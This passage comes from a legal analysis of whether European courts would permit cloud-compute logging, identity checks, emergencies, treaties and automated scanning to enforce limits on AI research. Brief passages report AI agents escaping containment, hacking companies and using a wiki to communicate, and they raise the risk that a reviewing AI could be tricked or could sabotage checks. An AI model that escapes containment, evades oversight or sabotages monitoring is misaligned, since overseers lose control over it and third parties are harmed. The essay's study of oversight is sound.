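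The Strasbourg court has moved closer to the Luxembourg court's position. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), it found that a Slovenian law requiring everyone's telephone data to be stored for fourteen months violated the Convention. It had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to the police, but noted that no empirical data had demonstrated this. States outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, therefore also face limits on general retention, although the Strasbourg court has not developed a ranking as detailed as Luxembourg's.

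### Germany's overall account of surveillance

In March 2010, four years before *Digital Rights Ireland*, the German Constitutional Court declared void the German provisions that implemented the EU directive and made providers store everybody's traffic data for six months. It found their rules on data security, permitted uses, transparency and legal remedies too weak. Unlike the Court of Justice later, it did not object to storing everyone's data as such, but it held that six months was at the upper limit of what the Basic Law's protection of telecommunications secrecy could allow. It set lower requirements for using the stored data only to find the name behind an IP address.

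The judges accepted storage on this scale only as an exception. The state may not aim to record everything that people do, and the judges treated this limit as part of Germany's constitutional identity, which the country must defend in the EU and internationally. Before the legislature adds a new duty to store data, it must consider the collections that already exist. German lawyers now call this an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, an overall account of surveillance. A German court reviewing cloud logging would probably consider it together with the telephone, internet, travel and bank records that companies already had to keep, and could reject a logging duty that would have been acceptable by itself.

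Germany's federal government has proposed that internet providers keep IP addresses, and the data needed to match them to customers, for three months. The bill was still before the Bundestag in mid-November 2026, according to *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from the Piratenpartei, a small party that opposes it. Police could find out who was behind an address on an initial suspicion of a crime, without a judge's approval.

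Critics of the bill focus on how long data would be stored. The Federal Criminal Police Office examined about 66,000 suspected cases of child-abuse imagery and calculated that storing data for 14 days would have linked about 85% of them to an internet connection, and 26 days about 90%. The police and the government reply that these figures cannot be assumed to hold for other crimes. A government that wanted cloud companies to keep logs would also have to justify its chosen period, but with much less evidence, because nobody knows how long a forbidden training run usually goes unnoticed.

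### Advocate General Szpunar's proposal

Belgium is on its third data-retention law, after losing the first two in court. The current law, from 2022, requires twelve months' storage, according to the news service MLex (2026). The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice about the provisions that require or allow providers to keep data to detect fraud, malicious use and breaches of network security. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose proposals the judges may reject, delivered an opinion in the case, C-661/24 *Académie Fiscale*, on 3 September 2026.

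Szpunar proposed extending the HADOPI reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, sets out the conditions. A state could require companies to store everyone's data for any purpose that the ePrivacy Directive recognises, including fighting ordinary crime. Companies would have to keep the categories of data strictly apart for the whole storage period, so that nobody could combine them and draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. Storage would also have to stay within what is strictly necessary. The Belgian law would still fail because it does not require genuine separation and, in some circumstances, lets companies decide which data to keep and extend the storage period.

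Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, explain that Szpunar's reasons are largely practical. Because the law allows different records for each aim, companies have to maintain several overlapping sets of data, which is a burden and increases the risk of leaks. Berthélémy, who works for EDRi, and Lund, who works for the Danish group IT-Pol, agree that the case law has become too complicated, but object that Szpunar would simplify it by lowering the standard of protection. They attribute the complexity to exceptions that the Court granted because member states refused to apply its earlier rulings.

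The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the Irish case, in which the Court of Justice held that even perfect rules on access could not remedy the harm done by storing everyone's data. Szpunar could answer that keeping categories of data separate is a rule about storage, but separation suits requests that need a single answer, such as the name behind an IP address. Traffic and location data are useful to detectives because together they show who called whom, when and from where. Keeping the categories apart removes much of that value, while letting officials recombine them on request protects users from hackers and curious employees but not from the state.

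The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, had already warned in 2024 against extending the HADOPI ruling to more revealing data. Some governments interpret the ruling more broadly. Bavaria's interior minister, for example, holds that threats in Europe have changed and that compulsory storage of IP addresses is compatible with EU law.

The Court had not ruled by 20 November 2026, when Berthélémy and Lund published their criticism. The European Commission has also been considering a new EU retention law. It planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. In July, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet published the assessment and that at least one influential member state had reservations about a new law. No proposal had appeared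 by late November.

### Is renting computing power a telecoms service?

Most of these rulings rest on the ePrivacy Directive, which applies to publicly available electronic communications services. EU law defines these as internet access, services through which people communicate, such as email and messaging, and services that mainly convey signals. Cloud rental probably falls outside this definition, because customers use a network to reach the chips but pay for the computing. A chat or video-call tool from the same cloud company would be covered. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that an older definition did not cover Google's email service, because the service did not mainly convey signals. By then the EU legislature had rewritten the definition to include email, but it had added nothing similar for rented computing.

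Cloud customers would not lose much protection as a result. *La Quadrature du Net* also concerned a French duty on hosting companies, which store websites and other content for customers, to keep data identifying who posted it. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, read together with the Charter, also rules out requiring general and indiscriminate retention by such companies. Hosting is much more like cloud rental than telephony is, so customers challenging a logging duty would probably cite this part of the judgment first.

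A government could reply that the French data linked people to what they had published, whereas a computing log links an account to an amount of computation. Many accounts also belong to companies, and the GDPR protects only natural persons, so it would not cover a record that identified a company but nobody in it. It would cover the accounts of individual employees, which are the records an inspector would want to find out who had run an experiment.

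The EU could also pass a law extending the retention rules to cloud companies. *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), a Council of the EU summary of member states' views, reports that most governments want a future law to cover as many kinds of provider as possible. Their suggestions include hosting and cloud storage but not rented processors, and most governments want companies to keep the data for about a year. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, told the Commission that businesses serving other businesses might need an exemption. The Data Protection Board fears that general retention duties on so many services would amount to mass surveillance in practice.

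Identity checks, reports of the largest training jobs and logs of every customer's work reveal very different amounts of information, and European courts would probably treat them differently.

### Checking customers' identity

An identity check has the best prospects, because courts have already approved one that covers far more people. German law requires telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who buys a SIM card, including a prepaid one, and to keep these details until the end of the year after the customer leaves. Two civil liberties campaigners, Patrick and Jonas Breyer, complained that this made anonymous communication impossible. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one. It found that the interference was limited, because the details were few and did not include anyone's calls or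 movements, and that German law contained sufficient safeguards.

The Court of Justice agrees. In the Irish case it added that no EU law prevents a state from requiring sellers of prepaid SIM cards to check buyers' official documents, register the buyers and give the information to the authorities when necessary. That passage concerned serious crime, but the Court allows general storage of identity data for fighting crime of any kind. If a state may require identity records on practically everybody who owns a telephone, it can probably require them on people who rent thousands of chips. The proposals would usually exempt customers below a certain level of use, which would narrow the duty further.

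The rules on who may see the register would need more care. In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court struck down several provisions that let police and intelligence agencies ask telephone companies for customers' details. It did not object to storing the details, but to allowing requests without a specific danger or an initial suspicion of a crime. In 2022 the Court of Justice annulled an EU rule that had opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. Courts would probably uphold a register of cloud customers if only a designated agency could consult it, and only for a reason stated in the law, but probably not if competitors or journalists could browse it.

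A name also reveals more to someone who already has related information. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), police obtained the name behind an IP address that had shared certain files. The Strasbourg court noted that the name was harmless alone but, combined with the files, revealed a good deal about the person's interests and private life. Similarly, an agency learns little about each customer from a cloud company's customer list, but if it already has a description of a particular experiment and asks who ran it, the answer links a person to that research. A careful statute would require prior independent review of such requests, even if routine identity checks needed none.

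### Reporting very large training jobs

A second possible duty would require providers to report the customer, dates and total computation of any job whose total crossed a threshold. Cloud companies already keep most of the underlying figures for invoicing, so they would have to store little extra data.

The duty also meets EU law's demand for objective criteria that connect the stored data with the aim, which many retention laws have failed to meet. Size is such a criterion, since those who want a limit believe it is what makes a training run dangerous. The interference with private life would be slight, because customers with small jobs would not appear in the reports and those who did would mostly be companies.

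Much depends on the threshold at which a duty to keep records would apply. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must already notify the Commission when the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or when they know that it will. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. At that rate, sixteen of them, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, would need about twenty years to reach 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand would need less than two weeks. A cloud-reporting duty at the AI Act's level would therefore affect very few customers in Europe. A duty covering every job on sixteen chips would affect many university groups and small companies, most of them doing work that no proposal would restrict.

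Opponents could say that the AI Act already provides a milder measure, because developers report themselves. A government could easily answer that a developer who intends to break the rules will not send a notification, and that a report from the cloud company would reveal the omission.

Customers who split a large run among several providers are harder to monitor. The authorities could add up the pieces only if providers also reported smaller jobs, perhaps to a central office that matched customers across companies. But the lower the reporting threshold, the more the duty would resemble general retention. It might be better to require a report only when a customer's separate jobs were connected by a fast network or exchanged results, although providers could not always detect this.

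### Logging every customer's workloads

The broadest duty would require every provider to record every job its customers run. Each record would contain at least the account, the chips and the hours, and might also list the software, the files the job opened and the other computers it contacted. Hospitals, newspapers, law firms, film studios and students all rent computing, and hardly any of them have a link to restricted research. Logging everyone's work without suspicion would be the computing equivalent of general and indiscriminate retention, which the Court of Justice permits in the telecoms cases only against a serious threat to national security.

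Governments could argue that keeping computing logs should rank as a less serious interference, because the Court judges seriousness by whether the data allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. A record that a company ran 200 chips on a Tuesday night allows no such conclusions. This argument has some force for a log that records only accounts, chips and hours, but it weakens with each item added. File names and the addresses of other computers could show that a newspaper was analysing leaked documents, or that two scientists at rival institutes had started to collaborate.

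A log kept with the watertight separation that the HADOPI ruling requires would be useful only for some purposes. If a whistleblower reported that somebody had used a certain provider on a certain night to test a forbidden training method, the agency could ask which account had rented the chips, and a separated system could return one name. To search the logs for secret projects without a tip, the agency would need to combine identities, times, software and connections, which the separation is meant to prevent. Even if the judges adopted Szpunar's proposal, a separated log would therefore be of little use for finding projects that nobody had reported. In 2020 the Court also ruled that automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data is allowed only against a threat to national security.

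Supporters of logging would also have to show that it works, and the evidence from telecoms is thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study for the Commission in which police forces could not say in how many cases stored data had been decisive. A 2026 academic study of eleven member states between 2000 and 2019 found that crime fell after a retention law took effect, though only after at least a year. This was apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police caught more offenders. Developers might respond to logs in the same way, and a government could count that as a success. But European courts treat the feeling of being watched as a harm, as in the German census judgment, so a scheme that worked mainly by making developers feel watched would also harm them by doing so.

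Courts would compare general logging with narrower schemes, such as targeted retention by equipment, in which providers kept logs only for clusters above a certain size or for chips designed for AI. The Court has approved targeting by groups of people and by place, and in 2020 it gave airports and railway stations as examples of places. A data centre full of AI chips is arguably similar, since it is a limited location with an objective connection to the danger. Some member states also note that the Court has not ruled out other criteria.

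Governments object that targeted retention fails for ordinary crime because the police cannot predict who will commit a murder or where. The objection is weaker for large training runs, which can happen only where there are enough suitable chips. The criteria would still have to be selective. Belgium's 2022 law selects areas for targeted retention, but Berthélémy and Lund complain that the areas cover almost the whole country. A law that targeted every data centre with a modern graphics chip would face the same criticism.

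The other alternative is a quick freeze. After a tip from an employee or a foreign government, the agency would order a provider to preserve the data it already held about one customer, then ask a court for permission to read it. In the Irish case the Court held that the order need not be limited to people who were already suspects. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to preserve or hand over data for a criminal case. If a state made restricted research a crime, its investigators could probably use the regulation with many cloud companies.

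Member states consider a quick freeze insufficient alone, because the data may be gone before the order arrives. According to the Council of the EU, telecoms companies typically keep commercial records for anything from a few days to six months, and often keep no detailed records for flat-rate customers. This should be less of a problem with cloud companies, because they charge by use and need records to justify their invoices, and because a large training run lasts for weeks or months. A government that cared mainly about large runs would therefore find it hard to show that general logging was strictly necessary. A quick freeze would be less useful against small experiments, which may take an afternoon, and invoices are unlikely to include the details that distinguish a forbidden experiment from a permitted one.

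## Would the danger from AI, an emergency or a treaty loosen the limits?

The Court of Justice lets a state make companies store everybody's traffic and location data only to counter a serious threat to national security. A government that wanted to log all rented computing would therefore have good reason to describe advanced AI as such a threat. It might also argue that the right to life obliges it to act, or it might declare an emergency or sign a treaty that requires the monitoring. Any of these could strengthen the case for monitoring, but courts would still be able to review it.

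### Is losing control of AI a threat to national security?

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the EU defined the protection of national security as preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could gravely undermine a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social order, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state. In the Irish murder case (2022), the court said that a genuine and present or foreseeable threat requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances".

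Serious crime did not meet that threshold because it is a permanent risk, so a government could use it to justify general storage at any time. The judges also feared that equating the worst crimes with threats to national security would create a new category between national and public security, and so extend the wider powers to ordinary policing.

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct them or switch them off. If this happened on a large scale, it would easily be grave enough. The definition depends on what an activity could do to a country, so it probably does not matter that the developers mean no harm, although a strict reader could object that terrorists intend harm. The threshold is harder to meet, because the Court wants concrete circumstances and much of the argument about AI concerns systems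 that do not exist yet.

Official statements from late 2026 help a government argue that the danger from AI justifies looser limits. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a state body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. According to The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quoted Burnham as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping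 point".

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes real incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped supposedly secure internal environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached the internet and hacked into companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A judge looking for concrete circumstances would probably give more weight to these events than to any forecast.

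An opponent of monitoring could use much of the same material. The institute qualified its warning with "though remain highly uncertain". A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is also not evidence of a particular danger. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents of agents escaping containment but calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. In one of the three, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. That was alarming for the company responsible but came nowhere near destabilising a state.

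Expert opinion does not settle whether the danger from AI would loosen the limits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. A 10% chance of extinction would be enormous by any ordinary standard, and Scher and colleagues call it unacceptable. But the Court of Justice's threshold depends on whether something specific has happened that sets the threat apart from the permanent risks of life in society, not on probability multiplied by harm.

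On the evidence available in December 2026, a government could plausibly argue that the threat is foreseeable, especially if its own security services confirmed it in a detailed assessment. Its argument would be weaker if it relied on the general claim that AI is dangerous. The danger might also last as long as anyone knows how to build advanced AI. The government would then have to keep renewing a temporary storage order, but the Court has held that storage must not become systematic.

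AI-assisted cyberattacks meet the threshold more easily than loss of control does, because they have already happened and have identifiable victims. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had apparently helped in an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. But such attacks mainly justify better defences and inquiries into how people use existing models. They would do less to justify monitoring researchers who are trying to make training cheaper.

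National courts may allow governments more room than the EU Court of Justice does. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the case returned to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Turmo explains in *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection* that the Conseil reviewed the EU standards against a national understanding of security and the needs of the fight against terrorism. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), it treated preventing breaches of public order and tracking down offenders as aims of constitutional value. Its 2021 decision found that France faced a present threat from terrorism, espionage, foreign interference and the growing activity of extremist groups. It also told the government to reassess the threat regularly. A court that takes such a broad view of security might well treat AI as a threat too.

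If a government met the threshold, it would not have to link each customer to the danger. The Court held in 2020 that a serious threat to national security is itself enough to connect everyone's data with the aim of countering it. The government would still have to show that logging its own cloud customers was strictly necessary. That would be difficult if a few American and Chinese companies were doing the most dangerous work.

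### Companies remain subject to EU law

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice nevertheless applied EU law to duties to store data, because they fell on private companies.

The Court took the same view of handing data to the state in *Privacy International* (2020), decided the same day. Under a 1984 telecommunications act, British ministers had ordered telephone and internet companies to give the security and intelligence agencies their customers' traffic and location data in bulk. Privacy International, a campaign group, challenged the practice in the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies, which referred the case to the Court. The Court held that a company passing data to the state is itself processing personal data, so EU law applies regardless of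 who wants the data. In its press release on the 2020 judgments, the Court stated the general rule that the ePrivacy Directive applies to national laws requiring providers to retain data or forward it to a public authority.

The Court also rejected the British practice on its merits. It held that a state may not require companies to send everybody's data to its agencies, even to protect national security, because the agencies would then receive data on people with no link, however remote, to any threat. A state facing a serious threat may thus order companies to keep everyone's data, but not to send it all to an agency. If this distinction were applied by analogy to AI, a temporary duty on cloud companies to keep logs might survive, but a permanent feed of the same logs to a government monitoring centre probably would not.

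EU law does not apply when the state collects the data by its own means and places no duty on a company. An agency that hacked into a laboratory's servers, or tapped a cable itself, would have to comply with its national constitution and the Convention, but generally not with the Charter. This gives governments an odd incentive to prefer the more secret method. The boundary is hard to draw because the state increasingly relies on private suppliers. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* describes the reach of EU law here as "unclear and convoluted", and notes that governments buy spyware and data-analysis tools from companies such as Palantir.

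The EU legislature has made the limits less clear by exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act, even when a private company operates them. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exemption contradicts the Court's earlier case law, but expects other laws and the difficulty of separating national from public security to limit its effect. An AI tool that scanned code only for an intelligence service could fall outside the AI Act. If a cloud company had to run the tool on its customers' files, the GDPR would probably still apply to the company.

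### Does the right to life require monitoring?

Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life, and the Strasbourg court has long interpreted it as requiring states to protect people as well as not to kill them. A government could therefore claim that it was obliged, not merely allowed, to monitor dangerous research.

One form of the duty appears in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil had killed the boy's father, and the family complained that the police should have prevented it. The Court held that the police must do what they reasonably can when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. It found that the police had not breached this duty, and stressed that they must respect the limits on their powers, including the right to privacy. Few AI risks involve an identified victim, so this form of the duty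 rarely applies to research.

The duty to regulate dangerous activities fits better. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that states must have rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities, suited to the risk to life. Supervision here means inspecting sites and enforcing safety rules. The ruling could support a duty to supervise companies that train the most capable AI models, but it does not imply that a state must read researchers' messages.

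In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Strasbourg court extended the state's duties to a danger that is global, gradual and partly in the future. An association of more than two thousand older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more frequent and deadlier. By sixteen votes to one, the court found a violation of Article 8, which it read to include a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. Switzerland had not properly calculated how much greenhouse gas it could still emit, and had missed its earlier targets.

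The judgment helps advocates of AI regulation in two ways. A state cannot excuse itself by arguing that other countries cause most of the harm, and it has less discretion over whether to pursue serious targets than over how to meet them. The second point also counts against any duty to monitor, because the Court left Switzerland a wide choice of means. A government could likewise choose to control AI chips instead of monitoring researchers.

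It is doubtful that the reasoning extends to AI at all. The judges relied on a strong scientific consensus about the causes and effects of warming, set out in the reports of the UN's climate panel and accepted by governments in the Paris Agreement. They also emphasised that climate change differs from the dangers in earlier cases and needs its own approach. No comparable consensus exists on how likely people are to lose control of AI. An applicant could reply that the state can have a duty to assess the risk of a catastrophe even when scientists disagree about its probability, and that a duty to assess and plan for a catastrophe is much lighter than a duty to prevent one.

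German law faced the question of catastrophic technology in the 1970s, when a farmer challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor near his land at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. The administrative court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional and referred it to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the act in August 1978. The court reasoned that a law excluding every conceivable danger to life would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and practically rule out any licensing of technology. It held that the state must take the best available precautions under current science. The residual risk lies beyond the "threshold of practical reason", and citizens have to bear it as part of living in society.

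The judges also held that where the dangers are uncertain, parliament and the government must make the political choice, and courts should not substitute their own. Parliament itself must make a decision with such far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom. If new evidence later undermined its judgment, it could have to reconsider.

Supporters and opponents of AI monitoring could both cite *Kalkar*. Supporters would say that present AI development falls far short of the best available precautions, so the risk is not residual. Opponents would say that no law can eliminate the risk of a tiny team secretly making a dangerous discovery, and that the state need not watch everybody to try to do so.

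In 2010 a woman asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make the state act against experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that they could create black holes that would destroy the earth. The court refused to hear the complaint. It held that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving a coherent account of how the experiments could cause it, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. Someone who sued Germany for failing to monitor AI research could offer a much better account, supported by official assessments and documented incidents. But under its usual standard, the court finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or far from adequate. In 2021 the court applied that standard to Germany's climate law and found no breach, although it struck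 down parts of the law for other reasons.

One Strasbourg case did in effect require a state to give its police an investigative power. In 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. The police could not identify the person because Finnish law gave them no way to make the internet provider reveal the name behind the address. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. The Court of Justice of the EU has referred to the same line of cases, adding that investigators must respect due process and that a legal framework must balance the competing rights. If forbidden AI research had caused identifiable harm, a state might have to let its police find out who had rented the chips, but that duty would be much narrower than a duty to monitor researchers who have harmed nobody.

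The duty to protect life permits monitoring and might require some supervision of the largest projects, but no European judgment comes close to requiring surveillance of researchers. A government that relied on the duty would still need a clear law and would have to show that the monitoring was proportionate, although a court would give real weight to the lives at stake.

### Declaring an emergency

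Article 15 of the Convention lets a state depart from some of its obligations in "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation" and consistently with its other duties under international law. The state must also notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. It cannot suspend the bans on torture, slavery and punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time, or the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war. It could in principle suspend part of the protection for privacy and free expression, the rights that matter most to AI developers.

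The test for an emergency goes back to a case against the Greek military junta, which had seized power in 1967. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, required an actual or imminent danger that affects the whole nation and threatens the organised life of the community. The danger must also be so exceptional that the ordinary restrictions the Convention allows are plainly inadequate. The Commission found that Greece had not shown such a danger.

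The Strasbourg court usually accepts a government's judgment that an emergency exists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom suspended part of the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Other European states had faced the same terrorists without doing this. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court still accepted that there was an emergency. It held that a state need not wait for disaster before acting, and that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary.

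Those two holdings would help a government facing a possible AI catastrophe. But the United Kingdom lost the case because its detention power applied only to foreigners, although British citizens posed a similar threat, and the Court found this disproportionate. In 2018 Turkey lost two cases about journalists it had detained after the 2016 coup attempt. The Court again accepted that there was an emergency but found that it did not justify the detentions.

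An AI emergency would most easily meet the test after a specific event, such as an AI system copying itself to computers around the world and attacking power grids. A state could then probably order cloud companies to identify suspicious customers at once, and could probably search data centres without the usual warrants. A forecast that such a system might exist in a few years would be a much weaker basis. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last until safety research catches up, "potentially decades". Measures that were strictly required in the first month would be harder to defend in the tenth year.

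Most states would gain little from declaring an emergency, because Articles 8 and 10 already allow limits on rights that are necessary for national security or public safety. About ten Council of Europe states gave notice of a derogation during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while most of the others closed schools, shops and borders under the ordinary rules. A government that declared an emergency would in effect admit that its monitoring could not pass the normal test.

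A notice under Article 15 would not suspend the EU Charter or the German Basic Law either. The Charter has no general emergency clause, although its official explanations recognise that member states may still use Article 15 in matters of national defence and law and order. In 2022 the Court of Justice refused to let Lithuania rely on a declared emergency to detain asylum seekers merely because they had crossed the border illegally. The Basic Law provides for a state of defence only when an armed attack on Germany has happened or is imminent, and even then it allows only particular additional restrictions of basic rights.

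### Would a treaty override the rights?

Many supporters of a halt to AI development want an international agreement, but European courts have refused to accept as a general rule that a government's obligations to other countries take priority over its citizens' objections. They have refused even for decisions of the UN Security Council, which international law ranks above other treaties.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets in the EU frozen in 2001 after a UN Security Council committee listed him as linked to Osama bin Laden. Neither the UN nor the EU told him what the evidence was. The lower EU court held that it could hardly review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice disagreed. It held that no international agreement can displace the EU's constitutional principles, which include basic rights, so it could review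 the EU regulation that gave effect to the UN resolution, though not the resolution itself. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because he had not been able to defend himself or obtain a proper court review, but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the fault. In 2013 the Court also required at least one of the reasons for a listing to have a sufficient factual basis.

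The Strasbourg court reached a similar but milder result in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016). According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi had managed money for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland moved to confiscate his and his company's assets under a UN resolution, and the Swiss courts refused to examine whether he belonged on the sanctions list. The Strasbourg court presumed that the Security Council did not intend states to violate human rights. Because the resolution did not expressly bar court review, the court held that Swiss judges should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. It left open what would happen if a resolution did expressly bar review.

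Suppose an international AI body put a scientist on a list of people banned from restricted research, and Germany then cancelled the scientist's cloud accounts. If EU law governed the cancellation, the scientist could rely on *Kadi* to demand the reasons and challenge the facts in court. Outside the EU, in Switzerland for example, the scientist might be guaranteed only a check for arbitrariness. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need particular care here, because it puts an Executive Council led by the United States and China in charge and lets the parties change the limits after it takes effect. A scientist affected by the council's decisions would have no obvious international court to go to.

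Treaties about the exchange of information face a stricter test. Before the EU concludes a treaty, a member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether the treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds it is not, the treaty cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its founding treaties. The Parliament used this procedure for an agreement under which airlines would send Canada data on every passenger flying there from the EU.

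In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court accepted the general transfer because checking passengers before they land helps border officers find terrorists. But it found that the agreement could not be concluded as drafted. The draft would have let Canada receive sensitive data, such as passengers' religion or health, without a sufficient reason. It would also have let Canada keep everyone's data for five years, including data on travellers who had left without giving any cause for suspicion. The Court required independent review before officials used the data during a passenger's stay, except in urgent cases, and reliable, non-discriminatory criteria for automated checks. Canada could pass the data to a third country only if that country offered equivalent protection. The parties did not sign a replacement until 2024.

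An AI treaty that sent inspectors' findings to Washington and Beijing would raise the same questions, with less trust between the partners. Counts of chips and measurements of power use would cause little difficulty, because they mostly contain no personal data. Transcripts of interviews with European researchers, or lists of their employers, do contain it, so the EU would have to secure limits on their use, a date for deletion, independent oversight and a remedy for the researcher in each country that received them. China seems unlikely to accept European-style independent review of its security services. The negotiators might do better to have European inspectors conduct the interviews and report only whether they had found a violation.

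If member states signed such a treaty without the EU, these limits would still bind them where EU law applied, because a treaty that a state signs after joining the EU does not free it from its EU obligations. The Strasbourg court likewise holds that a state remains responsible under the Convention for treaty obligations it takes on after joining the Convention. In Germany, an ordinary treaty takes effect through a federal statute, which the Federal Constitutional Court can review even before the treaty is ratified.

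A treaty could nevertheless improve a government's position considerably. It would be evidence that many states regard the danger as serious, which would answer the objection that one country was acting alone. It would also make monitoring more useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A European country that monitored its own researchers while the leading companies continued elsewhere would gain even less, and would have trouble showing that the benefit outweighed the intrusion. If the United States and China had agreed to stop and to open their laboratories to inspection, the same European monitoring would help maintain the agreement.

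## Could software scan code, prompts and staff devices for forbidden research?

Logs of rented computing show who used which chips and when, but not whether the work was forbidden. To learn that, an inspector has to examine the work itself. In three of the methods in Scher's catalogue, software would do most of this examination.

An AI system would review the code of organisations likely to do forbidden research. Programmers already use automated tools to find bugs and security holes, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them. It would be harder to prove to outside inspectors that the review happened every time. It would also be harder to make sure that nobody could trick the reviewing AI and that it did not sabotage the check.

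Classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, would check people's exchanges with AI models to stop anyone from using a model for the forbidden research. AI companies already run classifiers to catch other prohibited uses.

Monitoring software would record activity on the work devices of the same organisations and of individual high-risk researchers. Inspectors would need enough access to confirm compliance, but could analyse the data automatically.

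According to Scher, designers could make such methods protect privacy by default, "only escalating to human review when needed". European courts accept that limiting human review in this way can make an intrusion less serious, but not that it removes the intrusion.

### When only a machine reads

A French law of 2015 let the authorities make telecoms companies run programs on their networks to detect connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. The programs did not identify anyone. The prime minister could authorise officials to identify the person behind a connection only after a program had flagged it.

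In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice treated automated screening as general and indiscriminate processing, because the programs compared every user's traffic and location data with criteria the authorities had set. It called the interference particularly serious and allowed it only against a serious threat to national security. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision to use such programs. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine every hit before the authorities act against anyone. Classifiers that scan prompts would also examine content, so a court would hardly apply a milder rule to them.

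The German Constitutional Court has reversed its position on whether a scan that finds nothing interferes with a person's rights. In 2008 it held that a police camera did not interfere with a driver's rights if it compared the number plate with a wanted list, found no match and deleted the record at once. In December 2018, in a case from Bavaria, it held that the police interfere with the rights of every driver they check, because checking drivers who turn out not to be wanted is a deliberate part of the search. By the same reasoning, a developer whose code passes the AI review without an alert has still been searched. The court still allowed number-plate checks, but only for a sufficiently weighty reason.

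In February 2023 the same court ruled on software that analyses data the police already hold. Under a state law, police in Hesse used a platform from the American company Palantir to link separate databases. Hamburg had passed a similar law but not yet used it. The judges held that such analysis is a new interference, because it can produce knowledge about a person that no single database contained. Its severity depends on the kind and amount of data and on the methods the law permits. If a law sets few limits on the data or the methods, the police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life, from a danger that has begun to take concrete shape. Both laws allowed broader use, so the court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

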